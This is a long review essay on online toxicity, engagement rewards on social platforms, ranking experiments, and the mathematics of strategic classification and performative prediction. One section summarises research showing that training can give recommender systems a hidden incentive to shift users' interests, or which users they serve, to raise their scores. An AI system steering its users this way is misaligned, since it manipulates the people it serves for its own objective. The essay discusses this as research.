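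This is good evidence that people were rude online long before like buttons, but it doesn't contradict the results for Congress. A group's average score can rise from 12 to 15 while the share of comments above 60 barely changes. The datasets also cover different topics and users, so they can't show whether any particular group became ruder.

In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) followed individual users. They analyzed 123 million comments by a million Reddit users from 2005 to 2022, and 122 million edits to Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Before about 2013, users on both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed. After that, they tended to become more toxic. On Reddit, the share of a user's comments with more downvotes than upvotes showed the same reversal around 2015. Downvotes come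 from readers, so this measure doesn't depend on the toxicity classifier.

The reversal on Reddit is what one would expect if users had started to learn rudeness from rewards, but a similar change occurred on Wikipedia's talk pages, which have no like counts and no feed ranked by engagement. The change on Wikipedia was clear only among the least active users. A shift in politics or the wider culture could have affected both sites. On Reddit, comments that lose votes also became more common the longer a user had been on the site, which is the opposite of what one would expect if users simply learned from votes.

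Much of the difference in toxicity between users was there from the start. Reddit's most active users were the most toxic, and their first comments already scored higher for toxicity than other users' did. Wikipedia's most active users were the least toxic, also from the start. A site whose heaviest users are its rudest can therefore seem to make people ruder when it mostly attracts and keeps people who were already rude.

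### Newer tests of whether politicians learn from reactions

Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, looked for learning in 1.59 million tweets that British, Spanish and Greek members of parliament wrote in 2021. A classifier labeled each tweet positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the model predicted the average for the next period:

next sentiment = α × current sentiment + β × r⁺ + γ × r⁻

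Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the shares of all retweets that went to positive and negative tweets. On British tweets held back for testing, the model's typical error was 0.1419, compared with 0.1625 for a forecast that sentiment would stay the same. Formentin takes this as evidence that politicians adapt to feedback.

The 13% improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the naive forecast is easy to beat. Sentiment in one period had a correlation of only 0.42 with sentiment in the next, so it often drifted back toward its average. If its average and spread are stable, a forecast that allows for this drift, and ignores retweets entirely, has an error of

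√((1 − 0.42²) / (2 × (1 − 0.42))) ≈ 0.84

times the naive one. That is a 16% improvement with no feedback in the model. The test therefore doesn't show that retweets add anything.

Formentin also estimated separate coefficients for the most active politicians. Those in government parties seemed to respond more to positive retweets, and those in the opposition more to negative ones. But r⁺ and r⁻ pool the retweets of all politicians, so these estimates reflect how politicians react to the general mood more than how they learn from their own results. Sentiment is also a poor measure of incivility. A tweet warning that a budget will increase child poverty is negative but civil, and in Congress negativity fell while incivility rose.

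*From Attention to Dialogue* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied about 82,000 posts in which US state legislators replied to, mentioned or retweeted someone from the other side in 2020 and 2021. It compared each post's engagement with the legislator's own recent median, which removes the advantage of having a large following. Republicans got more engagement when their replies to the other side were uncivil. In mentions, however, incivility reduced engagement by about 8% for Democrats and about 21% for Republicans.

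Legislators' replies and mentions did not become angrier, more anxious or more toxic after a week in which their cross-party posts did well. Legislators did use more opinionated language, and in some cases they expressed more positive emotion, hedged more or gave more causal explanations. These changes were tiny, around a hundredth of a standard deviation.

This counts against the idea that any burst of attention makes politicians nastier. It is a weaker test of whether they repeat the insults that succeeded, because the measure of success covers all of a legislator's cross-party posts, including friendly ones. If a legislator's friendly posts did well, reinforcement should produce more friendly posts. Uncivil posts were also rare, at 2.3% of Democrats' cross-party posts and 1.1% of Republicans', so a small change in their frequency would be hard to detect.

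### How much hostility pays

*The Politics Attention Makes* (Törnberg, 2026) estimates which kinds of writing get attention on X and on two smaller networks, Bluesky and Mastodon. For each network, Törnberg trained a language model to predict a post's likes and shares from its text alone, after adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting. The X data covered about 813,000 posts from October 2023 to September 2025, from users in general, not only politicians.

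On X, predicted likes rose with toxicity up to a score of about 14 and then fell, and likes and shares combined followed the same pattern. On Bluesky, the peak was at about 31. The most successful 1% of posts on X were less toxic than posts overall, with a median score of 3.9 compared with 6.5. Mastodon's most toxic posts had high predicted rewards, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

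A score of 14 means that about one reader in seven would find the post rude. This is close to the average for Congress in 2019, although scores from different years may not be comparable. "Moderate hostility" here is therefore closer to a pointed remark than an insult. The low score also casts doubt on the fifteenfold advantage from the earlier study, whose model required rewards to keep growing up to a score of 100.

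Likes and shares go to different kinds of posts, however. Törnberg found that among X posts without links, those with insults, attacks on people's identity and general toxicity were shared more, while respectful and nuanced posts were shared less. Likes went more to personal stories and warmth. Someone who wants shares on X therefore has more reason to be hostile than someone who wants likes. On Mastodon, posts with reasoning, nuance and compassion were shared more, and insults had a smaller advantage.

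These are correlations between wording and predicted attention. They don't show that making a given post ruder would get it more shares, or that anyone learned to write more rudely. The models also capture only part of what makes posts succeed. For likes on X, the correlation between predicted and actual success was about 0.3.

### What a toxicity score can miss

Most of these findings depend on Perspective or a similar classifier. In Frimer and colleagues' own check, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a much less favorable test by Gervais and co-authors, also on congressional tweets. At the best possible cutoff, Perspective reached an F1 score of only 0.33 in finding the tweets that people had coded as uncivil. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged. For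 example, a classifier that finds half of the uncivil tweets, and is wrong about three out of four that it flags, has an F1 of 0.33.

Both results can be right. A score can be too unreliable to judge a single tweet and still be useful for an average over 100,000, because random errors mostly cancel out. Errors that change over time are the main threat to measuring a trend. Perspective scores only the text, without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, and it can score a harsh subject as if it were a harsh tone. A 2009 tweet saying that a congressman had one of the worst attendance records in Congress scored 45, although the complaint was about a fact. If politicians write more about violence or scandals, their average score could rise even if they are no ruder.

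Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a standard set of texts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The retraining matters less when a study scores all its texts at around the same time, as Blumer and Kleinberg did for Reddit, but it makes toxicity levels from different studies hard to compare. For this reason, Törnberg and Chueri didn't use Perspective for their trend. They also repeated their main analysis with a classifier that anyone can download, and incivility still rose.

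The older results will soon be harder to recheck because Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can at least compare new classifiers with it.

### Which claim holds up

The best-supported claim is that elected politicians became ruder on Twitter between 2009 and 2022. Two quite different classifiers show the increase, it appears in most of the 26 countries, and in Congress about three-quarters of it remains when each account is compared with itself over time. Average incivility rose modestly, though severe incivility roughly doubled from a low base.

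A general rise in rudeness among the public is unproven. Reddit users became more toxic over their time on the site after 2013, but comments on Usenet in the 1990s were about as toxic as comments on Twitter in the 2020s. These data also end by January 2023, so they can't show whether argument became ruder or more polite between then and 2026.

Some hostility earns attention, particularly in shares on X, but the reward is smaller and less uniform than the fifteenfold figure suggests. It is still unclear whether politicians became ruder because of this reward. The Granger analysis is the most direct evidence that they did, but it can't separate learning from events that provoke both politicians and their followers at the same time. Better evidence would come from changing what a platform rewards and seeing whether people then write differently.

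## What happened when platforms changed what they reward, 2018 to 2026

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would start to favor "meaningful social interactions" among friends and family over videos and articles that people consume passively. He said this would be better for users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, also describes a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

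### Facebook's new points and the parties' complaints

Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. It multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The ranker ordered the feed to encourage as much of this interaction as possible.

Before the multipliers were applied, a significant comment counted as much as 30 likes, so a post that started an argument could outrank a holiday photo that many more people liked. The ranker also ranked posts higher if it predicted they would draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, among people who might not know the original author.

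In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people say, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

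Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which the team attributed to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that "you use what works." The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. If these accounts are accurate, the parties adapted strategically, because they knew the rule had changed and rewrote their posts to suit it.

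The documents are good evidence of what the parties told Facebook, because its researchers had no obvious reason to invent complaints about their own product, but they are weaker evidence of what the parties did. The 80% figure is a team's own estimate, and outsiders can't check it by counting the party's posts because the report doesn't name the party. Politicians may also prefer to blame an algorithm for their attacks. BuzzFeed had a grievance too, because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

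Public data support only part of the story. The Washington Post, in a report carried by Stars and Stripes, described an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the social media analytics firm Sotrender. Negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, which is consistent with a change in what the platform rewarded. But the opposition party Civic Platform seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, three years before the new ranking. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The difference between the two parties resembles the gap between opposition and governing parties in other democracies, and suggests that losing an election may matter more than a ranking change. However, Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere.

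Facebook later withdrew some of the rewards. In the spring of 2020, it reduced the boost for expected reshares on civic and health topics, after tests in which this slowed the spread of false content. Zuckerberg resisted a broader change if it would reduce engagement. By October 2020, Facebook had also cut the value of an angry emoji from five points to zero. If parties had become more negative to please the algorithm, some might have become less negative after these changes. The only testimony on this comes from the social media chief of the far-right Confederation party, who told the Post that the party hadn't noticed much impact. He was talking about how well its posts did, not how the party wrote them.

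### Changing what people read

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. However, most of the large experiments changed only what users read, not how their own posts were rewarded.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment run with a TikTok-like Indian platform that has about 200 million users, given the pseudonym TipTop. From February 2023, the platform showed 2 million randomly chosen users a random selection of posts, while 6 million others kept the usual personalized feed. Kalra analyzed 231,814 active, Hindi-reading users from the two groups. In the first month, those with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. They also spent 35% less time on the app, so they may have shared fewer toxic posts simply because they shared less of everything.

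To separate these effects, Kalra split the number of toxic posts a user shares into three factors:

toxic posts shared = (toxic fraction of views) × (posts shared) × (toxic fraction of shares / toxic fraction of views)

The first factor is exposure, the second is how much the user shares overall, and the third is how selectively they share. The third factor is above 1 if the user shares toxic posts more readily than other posts.

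Kalra illustrates this with two imaginary users. The first has the usual feed, sees 15 posts, 5 of them toxic, and shares 9, 2 of them toxic. The second has a random feed, sees 9 posts, 2 of them toxic, and shares 4, 1 of them toxic. The number of toxic shares is the toxic proportion of posts seen, times the number of posts shared, times the ratio of the toxic proportion shared to the toxic proportion seen. This gives 0.33 × 9 × 0.67 = 2 for the first user and 0.22 × 4 × 1.125 = 1 for the second. Toxic sharing halves because the second user sees a smaller proportion of toxic posts and shares fewer posts overall, although this user picks out toxic posts more readily.

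The real data followed this pattern. Lower exposure did the most to reduce toxic sharing, and lower activity helped, but greater selectivity worked against them. The rate at which users shared the toxic posts they saw rose by 18%. (The totals imply a rise of only about 10%, since 0.80 / 0.73 ≈ 1.10, so the 18% is probably an average of individual users' rates.)

Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what they like. But the result doesn't require much seeking, since someone who likes to forward one toxic post a day can still do so when the feed offers two instead of five. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

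The experiment measured what users viewed and shared, not what they wrote. Most TipTop users don't create posts. The influencers who do had no reason to change theirs, because only 1% of the audience had a random feed.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured what people wrote. In 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them. For six weeks it hid any text that scored above 0.3 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, usually before the user could see it. This removed 7% of posts and comments and lowered the average toxicity of what these users saw by 73%.

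The users' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. The users also spent 9% less time on Facebook and more time on other sites, where the extension hid nothing.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call this contagion. It could be norm learning, in which people write more politely because others seem polite, or a lack of provocation, since a user who never sees an insult can't reply to it. Reinforcement is a less likely explanation because the extension changed only what its users saw. Their followers' feeds stayed the same, so followers could still reward rudeness as much as before.

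### Why hiding posts had no such effect on Nextdoor

In two much larger experiments, hiding offensive content did not lead users to write less of it. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, analyzed trials with 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a network for neighbors who join under their real names. In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments only after a user had reported them, by which time many people had seen them. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid those with a toxicity score of 0.7 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

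Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hiding content does not change behavior, even when the filter is strong, but the 95% reduction applied to very little offensive content. In the second trial, users without the filter saw about one offensive post in every 1,700 posts and one offensive comment in every 400 comments. By comparison, the browser extension had hidden about one item in 14. Nextdoor's filter barely changed the tone of what people read, so there was little for them to imitate.

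The trial could also easily have missed a moderate effect, such as the 25–30% drop in the browser experiment. Grüning and Katsaros estimate that they could reliably detect a change as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Users wrote an average of 0.002 offensive comments each, with a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the smallest reliably detectable change was about 0.0011 comments per user (0.02 × 0.055), or roughly half the average.

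The two results are therefore compatible. Hiding a large amount of mildly toxic text may make people write more politely, while hiding a few very offensive posts does little. But the browser experiment needs a larger replication, because its 742 volunteers were heavy desktop users and may not be typical.

### Giving authors feedback

Grüning and Katsaros think a hidden filter fails to change authors' behavior because it gives them no feedback on their own posts. They cite a Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and co-authors. When Facebook removed a comment and notified the person who wrote it, that person was less likely to post similar comments later. Merely hiding the comment had no significant effect.

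In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a prompt that appeared when a Twitter user was about to send a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. The prompt showed the text again and let the user edit it, delete it or send it anyway. For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter showed the prompt to half of 219,052 users who had written such replies. Those who were shown it averaged 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 averaged by the others, but sent just as many replies overall.

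The prompted users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, canceled 9% and revised 22%. Many of the revisions were cosmetic. Of 100 sampled revisions, 23 changed nothing of substance and 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The new version was less offensive in 37 cases and more offensive in 3.

The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. Prompted users were 4.3% less likely than the other group to write a second offensive reply during the experiment, and 12.9% less likely to write a fifth. These figures count all drafts, including replies the author then canceled.

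According to the published counts, the prompted group sent about 44,000 fewer offensive replies. Cancellations and successful revisions account for about 35,000 of these, and the group also drafted about 13,000 fewer. (The numbers don't add up exactly because the counts cover slightly different sets of replies.) So perhaps roughly a quarter of the effect came from people starting fewer offensive replies, and the rest from people cancelling or revising them after seeing the prompt.

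Some of that quarter may not reflect learning. Twitter used the same classifier to trigger the prompt and to measure the result, so a user who learned to disguise swear words could appear to have become more polite. Canceling one insult can also end a quarrel that would have produced several more. Users canceled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

Disapproval from other users may even increase hateful posting. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) followed people who had posted hateful messages on Gab, a network that tolerates them. Those who got dislikes wrote more hateful posts over the next three months, while those who got likes became less toxic in the short term, which is the opposite of what simple reinforcement predicts. But the study did not assign likes and dislikes at random, so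 the people who got dislikes may already have been getting angrier.

Another option is to leave likes in place and add a second score. Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, had the language model GPT-4o rate comments from 0 to 10 on prosocial qualities such as kindness, constructive participation and gratitude. They then showed 496 Americans political questions, each with four real Reddit comments, and asked which comment they would most like to post. Two of the four were popular but had low prosocial scores, and the other two were the reverse. Each participant answered one question under each of four conditions:

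| Scores shown | Chose a comment with a high prosocial score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| Prosocial score only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Wu and Zhao emphasize the rise from 50.9% to 68.5% when the prosocial score appeared beside the popularity score, but people did almost as well with no scores. Adding the prosocial score seems to have undone the harm from showing popularity, and a platform might achieve the same by hiding its like counts. The prosocial score worked best when shown alone, though participants may have just picked the higher number.

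Participants wrote nothing and got no reactions to their choices, so the study measures only which comments people prefer. It can't show whether authors would learn to write more kindly or to write whatever GPT-4o rates highly.

### Five alternative rankers

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of alternative rankers so far. From September 2024 to February 2025, people in the United States used a browser extension that either kept the normal ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or applied one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third showed political posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. A fourth showed posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties, and a fifth added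 news from credible sources. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

The main results came from asking participants to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The alternative rankers narrowed the gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other by about 1.5 points, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. The effect on the wider index of hostility between parties was only 0.027 standard deviations. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but a little more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

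Earlier experiments with Meta had found no effect on polarization from chronological feeds, fewer reshares or fewer posts by like-minded sources. The new result is more encouraging, but it covers only desktop users, and just 3,739 people answered the final survey.

The team also collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote. *Dependent Variables*, a description of the planned measurements, lists the average toxicity of these posts as an outcome, but Stray and colleagues leave that analysis to a companion paper. Even a clear drop in toxicity would show only how people respond to what they read. The participants' followers still had the normal ranking, so a conciliatory post reached no more people than before. The experiment couldn't test whether changing the ranking for all users would have larger effects, but Stray and colleagues expect it would, because politicians and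 journalists would then have a reason to write differently.

To test whether rewards change the tone of people's posts, a platform would have to change how many people see those posts. Mummalaneni (2026) describes a field experiment on Twitter that increased the engagement some users received by showing their posts to others more often. An experiment on tone would have to give the extra reach only to certain posts, such as civil ones. If authors then wrote more civil posts than a comparison group did, the changed reward would be the likely cause.

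### How platforms rank political posts now

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Its parent company, Meta, has since begun treating political content more like other content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* (last updated September 2025). It may recommend political posts from accounts that people don't follow, and users can adjust how much they see.

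X ranks posts in its For You feed by the weighted sum of predicted reactions described earlier, so a political post can rank higher by drawing likes and reposts. Meta says only that it uses "direct and indirect signals," so political parties have to work out for themselves how much comments affect a post's ranking.

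## Mathematical models of people who respond to a predictor, 2016 to 2020

Machine learning traditionally assumes that a model's future cases come from the same source as its training data, and that using the model doesn't change that source. This is reasonable for photographs of galaxies, but it fails when political parties rewrite their posts to suit a new Facebook ranking, because a ranker trained on older posts then has to rank posts written to suit it.

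Economists noticed the problem much earlier. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so undermines itself, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a candidate would get 20% of the vote after a forecast of 0%, and 70% after a forecast of 100%. If the vote rises linearly with the forecast, a forecast of 40% produces a vote of 40%. Machine learning theory left out this kind of feedback until recently.

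### Changing features to pass a test

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; published in conference proceedings in 2016) treated classification as a game. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents who find out can fill the attic with unread books.

One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier f that gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The other, the Contestant, has features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant chooses the y that maximizes

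f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejected to accepted raises a person's payoff by 1 − (−1) = 2, so people change their features only if the change gets them accepted and making it lowers their payoff by less than 2. The Jury knows this and tries to give each person the label that is correct for their original features.

Suppose each book costs 0.1, so a family will buy at most 19, and the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. If the school requires 101 books, every family with 82 or more gets in. If it requires 120, it admits exactly the families it wants, because a family with 101 books will buy 19 more, while a family with 100 would have to spend 2 and won't.

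Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to set such a bar from examples when the cost of a change is the difference in price between two states, as it is with books. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a locally optimal one is also computationally hard.

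They tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the method's assumptions about how hard gaming was for them were wrong. But the spammers' responses were simulated. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) also simulated responses, and found that the accuracy of a classifier that ignored gaming fell from 81% to about 54%, barely better than guessing. These simulations show how gaming could affect a classifier, but they don't measure how much people actually game.

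The higher bar that makes the school more accurate also costs some families money. A family with 105 books had to buy nothing when the bar was 101, but with the bar at 120 it has to buy 15 books that nobody will read. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost to qualified people of being accepted the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, this burden increases whenever an institution becomes more accurate than it would be with a bar set as if nobody gamed. They also show that the burden can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

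### When the data depend on the model

Strategic classification needs a theory of why people change, but *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models the change without one. In the paper, θ is a model's settings and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when that model is in use. The mathematics is the same whether D(θ) differs between models because of reinforcement, imitation, strategy or a change in who takes part.

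They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, meaning how badly it does there, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

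A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Stability is defined by comparing all models on the same data, whereas optimality is defined by evaluating each model on the data that people would produce in response to it.

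Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining on the latest batch, and a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data can move when θ changes by one unit. γ is a lower bound on the loss's curvature in θ, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

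If people respond too strongly or too abruptly, a model's predictions may never settle, however often it is retrained. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, which causes the opposite outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

The researchers also simulated a lender whose applicants could adjust three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but did not settle when they responded strongly. A more gradual form of retraining sometimes settled even when the response was too strong for the theorem to guarantee it, so the theoretical limits can be stricter than necessary in a particular case.

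### A ranker that promotes heated posts

In an invented example, a ranker promotes heated posts with weight θ, and posters respond by supplying more heat:

z = 10 + 0.25θ

The loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Here zθ is the engagement the platform gains by promoting heat, and θ²/2 is the harm this does to the platform, perhaps because readers leave. For a fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining sets the weight equal to the current heat.

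With θ = 0, posters supply a heat of 10, so the first retraining sets the weight to 10. Posters respond with a heat of 12.5, so the second retraining sets the weight to 12.5, and the third sets it to 13.1. The weight settles at 10 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 13.3. In this example γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance to the stable point shrinks to a quarter with each retraining.

A ranker that takes the posters' response into account minimizes the performative risk instead:

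PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (10 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − 10θ

This loss is lowest at θ = 20, where it is −100, compared with −88.9 at the stable point. Posters then supply a heat of 15. Taking people's response into account has made the ranker promote heat more strongly and made the posts more heated.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such gains by separating learning, which means finding a better model for the current data, from steering, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. Raising the weight from 13.3 to 20 would increase the loss by 22.2 if posters didn't change. But posters become more heated in response, which reduces the loss by 33.3, so the whole gain comes from steering.

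A developer who looked only at the latest data would not see this advantage. At θ = 20 the heat is 15, so retraining once would lower the weight to 15, and further retraining would eventually return it to 13.3.

Anticipating the response can also reduce the pressure on posters, if the designers include the harm from heat in the loss. Suppose the platform adds 20z to the loss. Retraining still settles at 13.3, because the new term doesn't depend on θ when the posts are taken as given. The ranker that anticipates the response now does best at θ = 10, where heat is only 12.5.

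The gap between the two solutions can be much larger. If posters responded with 0.6 units of heat per unit of weight instead of 0.25, retraining under the original loss would settle at 25. But the performative risk would keep falling as the weight rose, so the best weight would be the highest one allowed. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and identify conditions under which the performative risk is convex, which makes the optimum easier to find.

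Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

### When training rewards changing the users

A company's system may steer users even if the company didn't plan it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when training leads a system to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The incentive to change users is hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though it didn't exist, and revealed if training can lead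 the system to act on it.

In one of the simplest tests, a program repeatedly chose between two actions, "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting gained it half a point more in the current round but lost it a full point in the next. The designers wanted the program to consider only the current round and therefore defect. An ordinary learning algorithm set up this way almost always defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because selection revealed an incentive that each program's own updates did not reflect. Those updates were still based only on the current round, but programs that had cooperated tended to have higher scores when they were compared, so more of them were kept.

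This can also happen without population-based training. Q-learning, another common algorithm, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without any selection, but only from specially chosen starting conditions.

The same thing could happen to the ranker above. Suppose a company tries a weight of 13.3 in one country and 20 in a similar one, waits for posters to adjust, and keeps the weight with the lower loss. It will keep 20, even if nobody at the company meant to make posts more heated.

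Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top increased a user's interest in its topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return, which changed the mix of users. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and made both users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained normally.

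The researchers call the simulation extremely crude. They built it so that recommendations would change users, and the result held only when membership shifted faster than interests. The simulation therefore shows that a training method can increase these changes, but it gives little evidence of how much real recommenders change users.

As a remedy, they proposed rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited another. The rotation nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the simple test but made no significant difference to the news recommender's effect on its users.

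### What the models assume about people

The basic model of strategic classification assumes that people know the rule and change their behavior exactly when doing so leaves them better off. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that people should then cluster at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. In the school example, no family would end up with between 101 and 119 books.

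Real data often don't match the model. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff for prime loans, but the distribution of scores from 2003 shows no jump there. Yelp ratings also show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them up to the next half star. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps, because teachers nudged students' scores over the passing mark while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading. The model may fit people best when, like those teachers, they know the rule and control the score.

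Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that stable points can disappear if even a small share of people don't respond strategically. They propose that each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Under this assumption, stable points are more robust and the threshold for acceptance is lower, so an institution that assumes people game the rule perfectly may burden qualified people more than necessary.

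Studies of actual responses support the idea that people make mistakes. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), researchers gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that determined cash transfers based on how they used their phones. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people sometimes put effort into the wrong changes. In a user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), most participants responded poorly even after an explanation of which features mattered. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the rational person with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and risks.

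Performative prediction avoids assumptions about motives, but *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it assumes the data change smoothly. The original version also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever models came before it. That is doubtful for posters with strong habits, who might keep writing heated posts long after the ranker stopped promoting them. D(θ) also doesn't distinguish a poster who feigns anger to reach more people from one who has become angrier, so the framework can't by itself describe a change in what people want.

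Later versions allow for memory, several competing models, and users who lose trust after bad predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the conditions of the 2020 theorem and gives the first guarantees of finding stable points for some common loss functions that don't curve sharply enough to meet them.

Competition can also limit a platform's power to steer its users. The ranker that chose a weight of 20 had no competitors. In a simple model described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two platforms with interchangeable services have no such power, because users lose nothing by switching. A poster with a large following on one network can't switch as easily, since the followers may not move too.

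## How prompts changed as chatbots spread, 2022 to 2026

The only feedback chatbot users get on a prompt (a message typed to a language model) is how useful the answer is. Many people assume that this is enough to teach users to write better prompts. On that view, people who took up ChatGPT after its release in November 2022 began with clumsy prompts, saw which ones worked, and steadily improved. Prompt drift, meaning change over time in the wording, length, politeness or structure of prompts, would then mostly reflect individuals learning.

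Prompts have drifted, but studies of different chatbots disagree about the direction.

### Averages that point in different directions

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed conversations with Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, from April to September 2024. Over those six months, the average length of users' sentences, the researchers' measure of complexity, grew about 1.5 times, as did the number of messages users sent per conversation. Quick factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49% and requests to find a website from 5% to 2%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%.

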